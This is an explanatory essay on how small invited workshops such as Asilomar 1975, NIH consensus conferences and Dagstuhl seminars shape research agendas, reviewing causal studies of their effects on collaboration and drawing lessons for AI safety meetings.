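# How small expert workshops have set research agendas, and what that means for AI safety

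## What an invited workshop is and what it means to set a research agenda

An invited workshop is a meeting of roughly 20 to 150 people whom the organisers choose or admit. It usually lasts a few days and deals with one subject. Scientists hold such meetings to compare unpublished results, find collaborators, weigh evidence, and occasionally agree on rules for dangerous work. People who write about science often credit a particular workshop with deciding what a whole field studied next. That claim matters in practice for AI safety, the research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, where researchers have held such workshops since 2015.

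A research agenda is a stated set of questions that a field, a funder or a group treats as the ones to work on next. Publishing a list of questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on them. Workshop participants can also start working on the same problem without writing a list, which is much harder to detect afterwards.

An agenda depends on a framing, which is the way people define a problem, including which questions count as part of it. In 1975, researchers met at Asilomar, California, to review work on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), they also met to discuss ways of dealing with the work's "potential biohazards". Someone who starts from biohazards will ask how to stop engineered organisms from escaping, while someone who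 starts from the question of who should control the technology will ask about law, ownership and public consent, and will probably want different people at the meeting.

### Four formats

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, ran consensus conferences on medical topics where strong evidence existed but had not reached ordinary practice. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* describes the procedure. About six weeks beforehand, a panel of 12 to 16 people received a systematic review of the research. At the conference, they spent a day and a half listening to about 21 speakers, most of them experts who might hold strong opinions, and to comments from a public audience. The panel wrote a draft that afternoon and evening, presented it to the audience the next morning, and could then revise it in private. The result was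 a consensus statement, a document issued as the agreed view of a panel or meeting. Panellists could have no financial or career interest in the topic, and could not have published on it or taken a public position. *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, a philosophical paper on such conferences, likens the panel to a jury. Anyone could attend, so only the panel and the speakers count as invited.

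Asilomar was a one-off meeting about a risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they limited attendance to encourage frank discussion. They invited people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts on the possible hazards. The 155 participants were 83 people from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists. Small working groups met once or twice beforehand to choose speakers and draft papers. The meeting ran for four days. At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a statement, and the participants voted on it by show of hands. The meeting was taped for the archive, but no proceedings were published.

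Dagstuhl seminars are a standing series in computer science at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminars*, two to four established researchers propose a topic and a guest list, which the centre's scientific directorate reviews. About 25 or about 40 people then come for three or five days. Nobody has to submit a paper or give a talk, and the programme develops through discussion. Junior researchers and people from industry can ask to attend. Most seminars deal with an established field, though the centre says it has also started new directions by bringing separate fields together.

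The Gordon Research Conferences, which began in 1931, cover mainly the natural sciences. People apply to attend, and the chair selects from the applicants. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, put the usual attendance at 80 to 150, and Gordon Research Conferences' *About GRC* gives the current limit as 200. Frontiers of Science's *A Distinctive Operating Formula* describes a routine of five days at a remote site, with talks in the morning and evening and free afternoons for sport and conversation. Everything is off the record, so the organisation publishes no proceedings and forbids published papers from referring to the conference. This may well improve discussion, but it also removes much of the evidence a historian would need to connect a later paper to the meeting.

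### Four routes from a meeting to a change in research

The simplest way a workshop can shape research is by introducing two people who then find a common problem and write a paper together. To show this, an evaluator needs publication records from before and after the meeting, both for attendees and for similar people who did not attend. Random assignment is better still. *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012) used it in a field experiment on bringing researchers together within the Harvard Medical School system. But a new partnership doesn't necessarily mean a new agenda. The two might have studied the same question with other partners, so the evaluator also has to check whether their subject changed.

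A meeting can also publish priorities. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* notes that each NIH report answered five or six questions, which covered directions for future research as well as treatment. *Ideometrics*, a 2025 article on how scientists rank research ideas, lists expert panels and consensus conferences among the classical methods. Showing that a panel's recommendation set the agenda requires evidence that the question was not already common in print, and that researchers later took it up more often than comparable questions the panel had passed over. Citations to the panel's statement are weak evidence, because scientists can cite it to justify work already under way.

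Funding is a third route. A funder reads the recommendations and issues a call for proposals or moves part of its budget. Dated budgets and internal memos can document this, provided someone checks whether the money was new or the funder had relabelled existing grants. But funders often pay for the meeting as well. The National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation supported Asilomar, and NIH ran its own conferences. A funder that already cares about a topic may pay for a workshop and then for research on it, even if the workshop did not influence the decision to fund the research.

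Finally, a meeting can set rules for how research may proceed. Participants may call for a moratorium, which is an agreed temporary halt to certain experiments. They may also call for containment, which means using physical barriers or weakening engineered organisms so that they don't escape or survive outside the laboratory. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes that conference's containment guidelines as the model for those of NIH. This route is probably the easiest to trace, because an evaluator can compare the meeting's statement with the regulation and then look for experiments that laboratories dropped, delayed or redesigned. That evidence would not show whether officials would have written similar rules without the meeting.

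### Why growth after a meeting proves little

Rapid growth in a field after a workshop is weak evidence that the workshop caused it, because organisers don't choose topics at random. Gordon Research Conferences' *Proposing a New Gordon Research Conference* calls for topics in "vital, emerging areas of science", and a proposal needs the backing of leading scientists in the discipline. A topic that meets those conditions was likely to grow anyway. NIH instead required an adequate base of existing evidence, so its topics were further along. Research on a nearly settled question may well decline after a conference, and that decline would be equally weak evidence of the conference's effect.

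The same goes for people. In *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks*, Staudt, Schumm and colleagues (2013) calculated a centrality score for authors in a large computer science database. Authors score highly by publishing a lot and by publishing with others who score highly. The median score of Dagstuhl invitees was about sixteen times that of other authors. Such people would have published influential work even if the seminar had never taken place.

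Evaluators want to know a workshop's effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the meeting (the counterfactual). The counterfactual "cannot be observed, and so must be estimated" (Frontier Economics, *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation*, 2024). Evaluators usually estimate it using a comparison group of similar people or topics without the meeting.

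An invented example shows how much this can matter. Researchers publish 20 papers on a topic in the year before a workshop and 50 in the third year after it. The organisers report a gain of 30. An evaluator then finds five other topics that had also grown at the same pace to 20 papers before the workshop, but never had a workshop of their own. In the third year, they have 30, 36, 41, 48 and 55 papers, an average of 42. The evaluator therefore estimates a counterfactual of 42 papers and an effect of 8. But one topic reached 55 papers without a workshop, so with only one workshop to study, the evaluator cannot tell a modest effect from ordinary variation.

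The difficult part is finding a suitable comparison group. Chai and Freeman took 1,254 people who attended 15 Gordon conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995 and matched each to one or two researchers who had not attended, first on research subject, then on years of experience, publications, collaborations and citations. They also checked that the two groups had followed parallel trends in the years before the conference, because two researchers can have similar records at one moment while one is rising faster. Even so, matching cannot account for a scientist's private reasons for applying. Chai and Freeman had first planned to compare attendees with people whom the organisers had accepted but who did not come. That would have dealt with much of the problem, but privacy restrictions on the data prevented it.

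Staudt and colleagues instead looked for "area launchers", seminars whose guests did not overlap strongly with the participants of any one existing conference. If near-strangers start writing papers together after a seminar, prior acquaintance is less likely to be the reason.

Most claims about workshops rest on much less evidence. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl's Impact* lists publications, going back to 1990, that followed from its seminars. The centre asks participants to report new publications and to acknowledge the seminar in print. The list shows that participants credit the seminars, but it includes no papers by similar people who did not attend. The UK Treasury's guidance, *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, counts designs without a comparison group among the weaker ones, since "any number of factors" could have produced the result measured afterwards.

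### Three views of what workshops do

Some scholars argue that meetings set agendas. *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) describes "field-configuring events", temporary gatherings that shape the development of a profession, technology or industry. People from different organisations meet face to face, make sense of their field together, and leave with contacts and reputations that they can use elsewhere. Some events have what Lampel and Meyer call a strong mandate, because key people grant them formal authority or because they have few rivals for legitimacy. Others are useful only for networking. One of their examples is the first investment conference on nanotechnology, which they say helped turn a scientific technology into a recognised commercial sector. They also note that fields produce events, and that events often fail to do what their organisers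 intended. Examples of meetings that changed a field also don't show how often meetings do so. If the view is right, topics with a workshop should start to grow faster than comparable topics after the meeting.

Others think that meetings mostly record what was coming anyway. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued in 2007 that NIH conferences typically took place after researchers had already reached agreement, and so served mainly to publicize it. A National Academies volume gives this some support, reporting that NIH had meant to evaluate emerging technologies but that even in the early years its panels took up some that were already in wide use. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* raises two objections. Solomon examined only two of more than 157 conferences in detail, without explaining why they were typical. And a Danish conference on breast cancer screening in 1983 reached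 a different conclusion from the NIH conference of 1977, which would be surprising if both simply recorded what experts already believed. But six years had passed and, as Solomon later pointed out, countries differ in their resources and values, which weakens the second objection.

A workshop that only records what specialists already agree on could still influence people outside their group, such as funders. Fins (2016), reviewing Solomon's book *Making Medical Knowledge*, describes panels that endorsed results which specialists accepted but many doctors had yet to use. The view that meetings merely record agreement therefore needs evidence that the agreement was in print before the meeting, and that people outside the specialist group later acted no differently on the workshop's topic than on similar ones.

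Meetings may change agendas by narrowing them to the interests of the people invited. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* warns that organisers can fill a panel with supporters of one position, and that strong advocacy can bias the outcome, as money can. According to Fins, Solomon's worries include groupthink and settling open questions too early. *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014) says that such conferences may aim at consensus "or at least the appearance of consensus", and proposes as one test that they consider all the available evidence.

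Invitation rules offer only partial protection. NIH kept people with a stake in the topic off its panels, which left the judgement to people who knew less about it. The Asilomar organisers sought out scientists who were doing the research in question, most of whom the NIH rule would have barred from a panel. To find out whether a meeting narrowed a field, an evaluator would have to identify the questions that uninvited people were asking beforehand and check whether work later shifted from those questions to the ones the participants favoured. Counting publications would not reveal this shift, because the total could stay the same.

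## Whether to hold a meeting: evidence on who works together afterwards

Most of the measured evidence on scientific meetings is about who works with whom, because published papers list their authors, while changes in the questions a field asks are hard to measure. This evidence can help an organiser decide whether to hold a meeting at all. If the guests would have found the same partners anyway, the organiser needs another reason to spend the money and take up a week of everyone's time.

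Estimates of how meetings affect later collaboration range from no visible change to a 75% increase. The results are closer together than those percentages suggest, because much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers compared and how they counted.

### Guests and the people who stayed away

Staudt and colleagues could compare people who attended Dagstuhl seminars with invitees who didn't come. The centre gave them its records for seminars in the 2000s, which covered 11,625 guests. They matched 72% of the invitees to names in DBLP, a database that covers almost all of computer science. The team then mapped who co-wrote papers with whom in each year up to 2009 and aligned the yearly data by the date of each seminar.

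The two most relevant measures used by Staudt and colleagues are the share of all possible pairs in a group who wrote a paper together, and the share of the group's co-authored papers that had at least two group members as authors. If seminars create partnerships, both should rise among attendees and stay flat among invitees who did not attend. Staudt and colleagues found no such difference. In both groups, collaboration tended to rise before the seminar and fall slightly afterwards. They suggest that organisers invite people at the peak of their activity. If so, a simple before-and-after count could wrongly suggest that a seminar reduced collaboration.

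They also looked separately at ten "area launchers", the seminars for near-strangers. As expected, these guests had written together less beforehand, but their joint writing still didn't visibly jump afterwards. Splitting the authors by length of career showed no effect on newcomers either.

The clearest difference between the groups was that, even before the seminar, people who came had written with one another more than people who stayed away, although both groups published about as much. So the organisers invited prominent people, and those who accepted tended to be the ones who already worked together. An evaluator who looked only at the years after the seminar would have found attendees collaborating more and might have credited the seminar.

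This is decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Staudt and colleagues judged the trends from boxplots and gave no estimate of the effect or its margin of error. A seminar of 40 people contains 780 possible pairs, so one new partnership would raise the share of pairs who write together by about 0.13 percentage points, too little to see in a boxplot. Matching people by name also introduces errors. The area launchers are a rough category too, because Staudt and colleagues inferred them from attendance and picked the final ten by hand, without knowing what the organisers had intended.

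For the Gordon conferences, Chai and Freeman could compare attendees only with matched non-attendees. Matching misses people's private reasons for attending, so they also used instrumental variables. This method requires factors that affect whether someone attends but have no other influence on whom that person writes with. They chose distance from the venue, career stage, and how closely a researcher's record resembled that of the average attendee. They used these factors to predict attendance, then estimated the effect of predicted attendance.

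Across the whole sample, Chai and Freeman found no clear effect on a researcher's total collaborations (up 2.1%) or on collaborations with other attendees (down 1.8%). When they split the sample, collaborations with other attendees rose by 9.4% for people who had never written with anyone at the conference, and by 19.5% for people who had. It is odd that both groups gained when the whole sample did not. This may be partly because the calculations differ. People without earlier ties have a count of zero before the conference by definition, so for them Chai and Freeman used only the years afterwards.

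Chai and Freeman added one to every count of joint papers before taking logs, because many researchers had no joint papers with attendees in a given year and zero has no logarithm. The percentages are therefore increases in "joint papers plus one", though they are easy to misread as increases in joint papers. For a researcher who would otherwise have written none, the 9.4% amounts to roughly 0.09 of a joint paper a year.

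A bigger worry is that the estimate depends heavily on the instruments. Without them, the same comparison gave an increase of 10.5 times for people with no earlier ties, rather than 9.4%. Chai and Freeman take this drop as a sign that the instruments removed much of the bias from self-selection. They may be right, but career stage probably affects how many new partners a researcher finds even without a conference, which would make it an invalid instrument. Chai and Freeman also acknowledge a similar problem with distance, since the conferences clustered in New England and California, where many scientists work.

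### A cancelled conference and a random choice of room

Self-selection matters much less when a meeting is cancelled after people have planned to attend. In 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses the programme, which was already public, to identify who would have been there, and compares their later co-authorships with those of participants in the 2009, 2010 and 2011 meetings. To allow for general changes over those years, it subtracts the change in co-authorship among participants in a similar conference, the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, which went ahead every year.

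Campos and colleagues counted working papers and journal articles that appeared between about one and four years after each meeting, excluding pairs who were already presenting a paper together. The cancellation reduced the share of people who later wrote with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.1 points. Using a simpler calculation, they estimated a loss of 76 pairs out of 8.8 million possible ones.

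The drop in partnerships was clear between people at different institutions but not between people at the same one, as we would expect if conferences introduce people who rarely meet. The drop was also large among people whose papers belonged to the same broad theme of the programme. But sharing a session made no detectable difference, so the partnerships probably didn't come from attending the same talks.

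Campos and colleagues found no detectable change in participants' total number of papers when the conference was cancelled. Their estimates suggest that participants found other co-authors instead, but are too imprecise to settle it. These replacement partners may have been worse matches. Among collaborations that reached a journal, those between people from the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average than those between people whose conference took place.

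This is the strongest evidence here on the effect of holding a meeting, but it comes from one cancellation, so anything else unusual about that association's 2012 participants would affect the estimate. Campos and colleagues checked one possibility, a campaign to boycott Louisiana over same-sex marriage, and found no sign that the signatories had moved to the Midwest meeting instead. They also found little evidence that the result was explained by the loss of the job interviews that accompany the conference, which the storm cancelled too. The programme listed about 4,200 people, so an organiser can't assume that the 16% figure applies to a workshop for 30.

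*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports the randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School, which used groups much closer to workshop size. In early 2012, anyone who wanted to apply for $50,000 grants for medical imaging research had to attend one of three identical evening events. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their research ideas while the others walked around and talked to them, and then they swapped. Applications were due about five weeks later, and each needed at least two investigators.

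Nineteen of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs (0.16%) who came on the same night but were in different rooms. At the different-room rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so sharing a room accounts for about eight extra pairs, a 75% increase.

Boudreau and colleagues' 95% interval for the increase runs from 4% to 112%. Even that may overstate the evidence for an increase, because their simplest model is significant only at the 10% level, so its ordinary 95% interval would include zero. The random assignment is excellent, but the data include only 52 joint applications by pairs.

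The experiment also had no comparison group that didn't attend a meeting. People in different rooms heard the same introduction, shared a refreshment break and later received a booklet of everyone's posters. If this helped them find partners, the comparison between rooms understates the effect of the whole evening. But someone who applied with a person from the same room might otherwise have applied with someone from another room. In that case, the session changed who worked together but added fewer partnerships than the comparison suggests.

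### Which encounters lead to joint work

The extra applications at Harvard came from people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as oncology or neurology. Eleven of the 19 pairs who had shared a room were in the same area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs who had not. Sharing a room made no detectable difference for people from different clinical areas.

The pattern changed over a longer period. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, tracked the publications from 2013 to 2018 of 306 of the same scientists, those whose electronic badges had recorded whom they faced at close range during the event. Sharing a room had practically no average effect on later joint papers (0.007 fewer papers per pair, with a standard error of 0.014).

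Lane and colleagues found that this average combined gains for some pairs with losses for others. Pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, such as when one proposal spanned neurology and endocrinology and the other covered only neurology, wrote about 1.2 more papers together if they had talked. Pairs from exactly the same area wrote about one fewer if they had talked. Lane and colleagues think a tight grant deadline favours people who already understand each other's work, while a longer project gains more from complementary skills. They also found that same-area pairs who had talked cited each other less, which they attribute to competition.

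That explanation is sensible, but the gain for partial overlap needs replication before anyone uses it to decide whom to invite. Only 1.9% of the pairs, about 300, had partial overlap, and only around a quarter of all pairs had shared a room. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more. The contrast with same-area pairs is statistically clearer, but a few productive partnerships could still strongly affect it.

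Newer data come from Scialog meetings, where scientists discuss a theme in small groups, form teams and compete for seed funding. *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?*, a news item from RCSA, the American foundation that runs the meetings, describes a study of nine of them held between 2015 and 2021. The study covered 573 participants and more than 12,000 pairs of participants. Two people were more likely to form a team if they spent longer together and talked in smaller groups. Assigned discussion groups had a similar effect online and in person, but online meetings were about half as effective at building a wider community.

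An algorithm had assigned the groups, taking account of people's interests and who already knew whom, so the effect of a conversation could be hard to separate from the reasons for arranging it. The researchers could partly address this by comparing the actual schedules with many alternatives that the algorithm had also produced. But RCSA has a stake in the result, and its staff co-wrote the study. People also go to Scialog meetings partly to form teams, and 88% of participants submitted a proposal at the in-person meetings and 80% at the online ones. The findings are therefore more useful for deciding how to run a workshop than whether to hold one.

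### Why the results differ

The five main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| Study | Who is compared | People together | Outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staudt and colleagues | Attendees and absent invitees | Usually about 25 or 40 | Papers written within the group | Up to 2009 |
| Chai and Freeman | Attendees and matched non-attendees | Usually 80 to 150 | Papers written with attendees | Five years |
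| Campos and colleagues | Participants in a cancelled meeting and in meetings that went ahead | About 4,200 | Any new paper with another participant | About one to four years |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Pairs in the same room and in different rooms | 28 to 43 | Joint grant application | About five weeks |
| Lane and colleagues | The same kinds of pairs | 28 to 43 | Number of joint papers | Six years |

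The size of a meeting strongly affects these percentages. A random pair at the 2009 political science conference had about a 6 in 100,000 chance of writing together later, because most people in a crowd of 4,000 never speak to each other. In a room of 35, everyone can visit every poster. The 16% and the 75% are therefore changes from very different starting points, and one is a share of people while the other is a share of pairs.

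The two results are much closer when we count people. Because the conference was cancelled, 2.4 in every 100 participants missed out on a co-author from the programme. The eight extra pairs at Harvard contain at most 16 people, or 4 in every 100. This comparison still mixes papers with grant applications, so the match may be partly luck. But if a Dagstuhl seminar of 40 had an equally large effect, it would produce at most one extra pair, and Staudt and colleagues would still have found no effect, as they did.

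The two Harvard results probably differ in large part because they measure different outcomes. Two people can put their names on a short application within weeks, especially when the rules require a second investigator, but a paper takes far more work. The programme had money for about fifteen grants and received 224 applications, including those for some smaller prizes, so most of the new partnerships got little or no money to continue. A rise in joint proposals after a workshop therefore does not by itself show a rise in joint research.

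Follow-up can also be too short. Lane and colleagues mention William Earnshaw, a cell biologist who heard a talk by two computational researchers at a conference in 2013 and offered to help with laboratory methods. Their joint paper appeared in *Science* in 2018, so an evaluator who stopped counting after three years would have missed it.

Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, matters most for the null results. Campos and colleagues had almost 37,000 records of participation and could detect a 2.4-percentage-point change in the likelihood of finding a partner, but they couldn't tell whether total output had changed slightly. Staudt and colleagues had data on thousands of guests but didn't calculate a single formal estimate across all the seminars, which might have revealed a small effect or shown that even a small one was unlikely.

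### Whether anyone changed topic

Scientists who work with new partners don't always take up a new topic. A scientist can also change direction after a talk without ever writing with the speaker, and co-authorship records would not show that influence. One of the 18 life scientists whom Chai and Freeman interviewed, a molecular biologist in the United Kingdom, gave an example. The biologist's group had a theory but little confidence in it until a visitor from Harvard gave a talk about something quite different, which made a few experiments seem worthwhile.

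Citations capture some of this influence, although a citation shows only that someone noticed the work. Chai and Freeman found that attending the conference increased citations from new people by 28.4% for attendees whom nobody there had cited before.

Keywords come closer to measuring topics. The US National Library of Medicine labels biomedical articles with standard subject terms, and Chai and Freeman measured how much attendees' later papers shared the terms most common among people at their conference. Unsurprisingly, attendees whose publication records already resembled the conference average shared more of these terms afterwards. Because Chai and Freeman compared attendees only with each other, this result can't show that the conference moved anyone towards its subject.

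Lane and colleagues had a better test because scientists were assigned to rooms at random. For each pair, they counted the subject terms that one scientist had used before 2012 and the other began using only afterwards. On average, sharing a room made no clear difference. But among pairs who already shared between 3 and 11 terms, the proportion of their later terms that had passed from one to the other rose from 4.1% to 7.7% if they had talked. That is about six new terms per scientist, roughly as many as one article has.

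They also found that same-room pairs were more likely than other pairs to publish in specialist imaging journals (21% versus 6%). The papers that same-room pairs cited were also more likely to name an advanced imaging technology in the title (43% versus 31%). The event was about imaging, so this is the most direct evidence in these studies that a meeting can shift research towards its theme.

This evidence falls well short of showing that a meeting set an agenda. Everyone in both groups had come to an imaging event and wanted money for imaging research, so the comparison shows only the effect of an extra 90 minutes with particular people. The journal and citation results were follow-up checks, outside the main hypotheses. A subject term can also refer to an organ or a technique, and two scientists can use the same term while asking unrelated questions. To trace an agenda, an evaluator would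 need to classify the research questions.

### What a workshop of 30 might produce

The Harvard rates allow a rough forecast for a small workshop. Thirty people form 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs. At the different-room rate of 0.16% per pair, the expected number of joint applications is about 0.7, compared with about 1.2 at the same-room rate of 0.28%.

The session therefore adds about half an application. The ends of the published interval, 4% and 112%, give a gain of 0.03 to 0.8 applications. Under any of these figures, a single workshop could lead to two joint applications or none, so an evaluator would have to pool results from many workshops to detect the session's effect.

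The forecast is rough for several reasons, some of which could make it too high and others too low. The Harvard scientists worked within one medical system, where starting a project is easier than it is across countries. They also had a grant to compete for, a close deadline and a rule that required a partner. Without these, both figures would probably be lower. On the other hand, only 40 of the more than 26,000 pairs had published together before. Guests at an invited workshop are often better connected, so more of them would apply together anyway and fewer would need an introduction.

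A workshop also lasts longer than 90 minutes. Several days of meals and small-group discussions may well create more partnerships, as the Scialog findings on time spent together suggest. The 0.7 figure comes from people who attended the same event in different rooms, so the number with no event at all could be lower.

The guest list could matter more than any of this. Boudreau and colleagues' figures imply that 11 of about 820 pairs from the same clinical area applied together after sharing a room, compared with nine of about 2,400 such pairs in different rooms. If all 30 guests came from one area and applied together at these rates, meeting would raise the forecast from 1.6 joint applications to 5.8, a gain of about four instead of half of one. That calculation rests on only 20 joint applications, and Lane and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage would not carry over into joint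 papers.

Chai and Freeman put the cost of a Gordon conference at about $1,000 a person, including meals and housing for the week. A week for 30 people would cost about $30,000 before travel and take up 30 weeks of researchers' time. Even if a week worked several times better than 90 minutes, that is a lot of money and time for one or two extra joint applications. An organiser who only wants to introduce people should probably first try adding a poster session to a conference those people already attend. A separate workshop makes more sense when the group has something to decide together, such as which experiments are too dangerous to run.

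## Choosing the question and agreeing a statement: Asilomar 1975

The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 had to decide whether certain experiments with recombinant DNA could resume, and under what conditions. Seven months earlier, eleven American molecular biologists had asked colleagues around the world to stop those experiments. The participants agreed on an answer in three and a half days, and an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules the next day. But governments and funders had begun to act before the meeting, so it takes some care to separate what the meeting did from what was already under way.

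### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971, the Stanford University biochemist Paul Berg and his group planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA that bacteria can copy. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, would then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June, Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a tumour virus's genes to people. Berg consulted colleagues and, in the autumn, postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

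Much of this account comes from Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on recombinant DNA, so he had a stake in how people judged them. But he worked from the conference tapes, archives and interviews with participants.

In January 1973, Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier meeting, on the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the viruses had caused cancer in people. According to Fredrickson, the published proceedings don't mention recombinant DNA experiments.

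By then, the technique had become much easier. Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, had shown in 1972 that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so that pieces from different sources readily join. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told a Gordon conference on nucleic acids that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass on. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic.

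Two members of the audience asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the people still there talked for about half an hour, then voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee on the problem. They also agreed to publish the letter.

The Academy put Berg in charge. In April 1974, he and six colleagues met for a day, and in July they and four others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

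Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference* that, as far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium. Grace wrote this case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether Asilomar held lessons for AI.

### What the organisers left out

The problem could be framed in other ways. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Mertz's worries went beyond Pollack's. She had taken a course at MIT on the social consequences of manipulating genes, and she believed that society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. She dropped the experiment and stayed away from recombinant DNA afterwards.

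Berg heard similar views in 1971, when he presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes an account of about eighty people drinking beer and arguing about the ethics until midnight. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards instead, but couldn't get a chance to speak.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting could choose its subject. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist on the organising committee, opened the meeting by ruling out two topics, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. Yi, following the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, explains that the first raised ethical and political questions which could have obscured the technical discussion of hazards. Baltimore described recombinant DNA as "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting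 was not designed to deal with that.

The weapons ruling was awkward because the conference's own working group on plasmids had just called for an international treaty against military use. The group had written on the eve of the meeting that such use was perhaps the greatest hazard of all. On the last morning, someone asked why the organisers had left military use out of their draft. Baltimore answered that it was "a conscious decision", because opinion at the meeting was split. Some participants had told the organisers at length that the issue was a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry.

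Berg then proposed instead that nobody should do certain experiments with any containment "available today", and this passed with only a few dissenters. It was much weaker than the working group's request for a permanent ban on work for a particular purpose, because it would let the experiments go ahead once containment improved.

The omission probably made little legal difference. Shortly after the meeting, a US arms control official told Baltimore that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered new weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but had still started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar took part in the programme. A vote at the meeting seems unlikely to have stopped them.

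Baltimore's answer is good evidence that the organisers narrowed the question to protect the agreement, since he said openly that they had dropped a subject people disagreed about. It is less certain whether the agreement would have failed otherwise. Grace lists the scientific nature of the issue among the things that seemed to matter. She notes that an attempt to copy the Asilomar process for stem-cell research apparently failed because the disputes there were not scientific.

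A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 fits the same pattern. About 300 people discussed five broad themes, from biological weapons to public involvement. Cobb writes that they soon gave up on adopting a position document for each theme and instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of those attending. The 1975 meeting, by contrast, "had one limited aim, which could be attained by a vote". But the 2025 meeting might have struggled with a narrow question too, because it was about twice the size and its organisers had deliberately invited people with different attitudes to biotechnology.

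The organisers also focused on the near future, though perhaps not deliberately. Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

### Three and a half days and a show of hands

Even the narrow question was difficult. Berg told the participants on the first day that the organisers had no experience of reaching a decision like this. Three working groups were supposed to arrive with draft recommendations, but the animal virus group had misunderstood the schedule and wrote two pages the night before the meeting.

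On Tuesday, the plasmid group presented a long and strict classification of experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that the group's recommendations would become law. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they probably had too little experience. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the moratorium letter but now called for the pause to end without the group's restrictions.

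That afternoon, the biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment with weakened bacteria and DNA carriers. The idea appealed to scientists because they could resume work sooner without relying entirely on sealed rooms and careful technique. Specialists in a virus that infects bacteria stayed up that night and designed a safer version of it on paper. The animal virus group also changed its position. One member, the virologist Andrew Lewis, had dissented from its first report because he wanted the experiments to wait for safer carriers. A day later, all the group's signatories endorsed both physical and biological containment.

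On Wednesday evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement.

The organisers had until noon on Thursday to get the statement approved. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing support for one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. The discussion then stalled over which experiments needed which level of containment, and one participant protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's statement.

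As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole document. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Witnesses counted four or five hands against. Grace names Watson, Lederberg and Cohen as voting against. Fredrickson adds the geneticist Waclaw Szybalski and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who both told him they had voted no.

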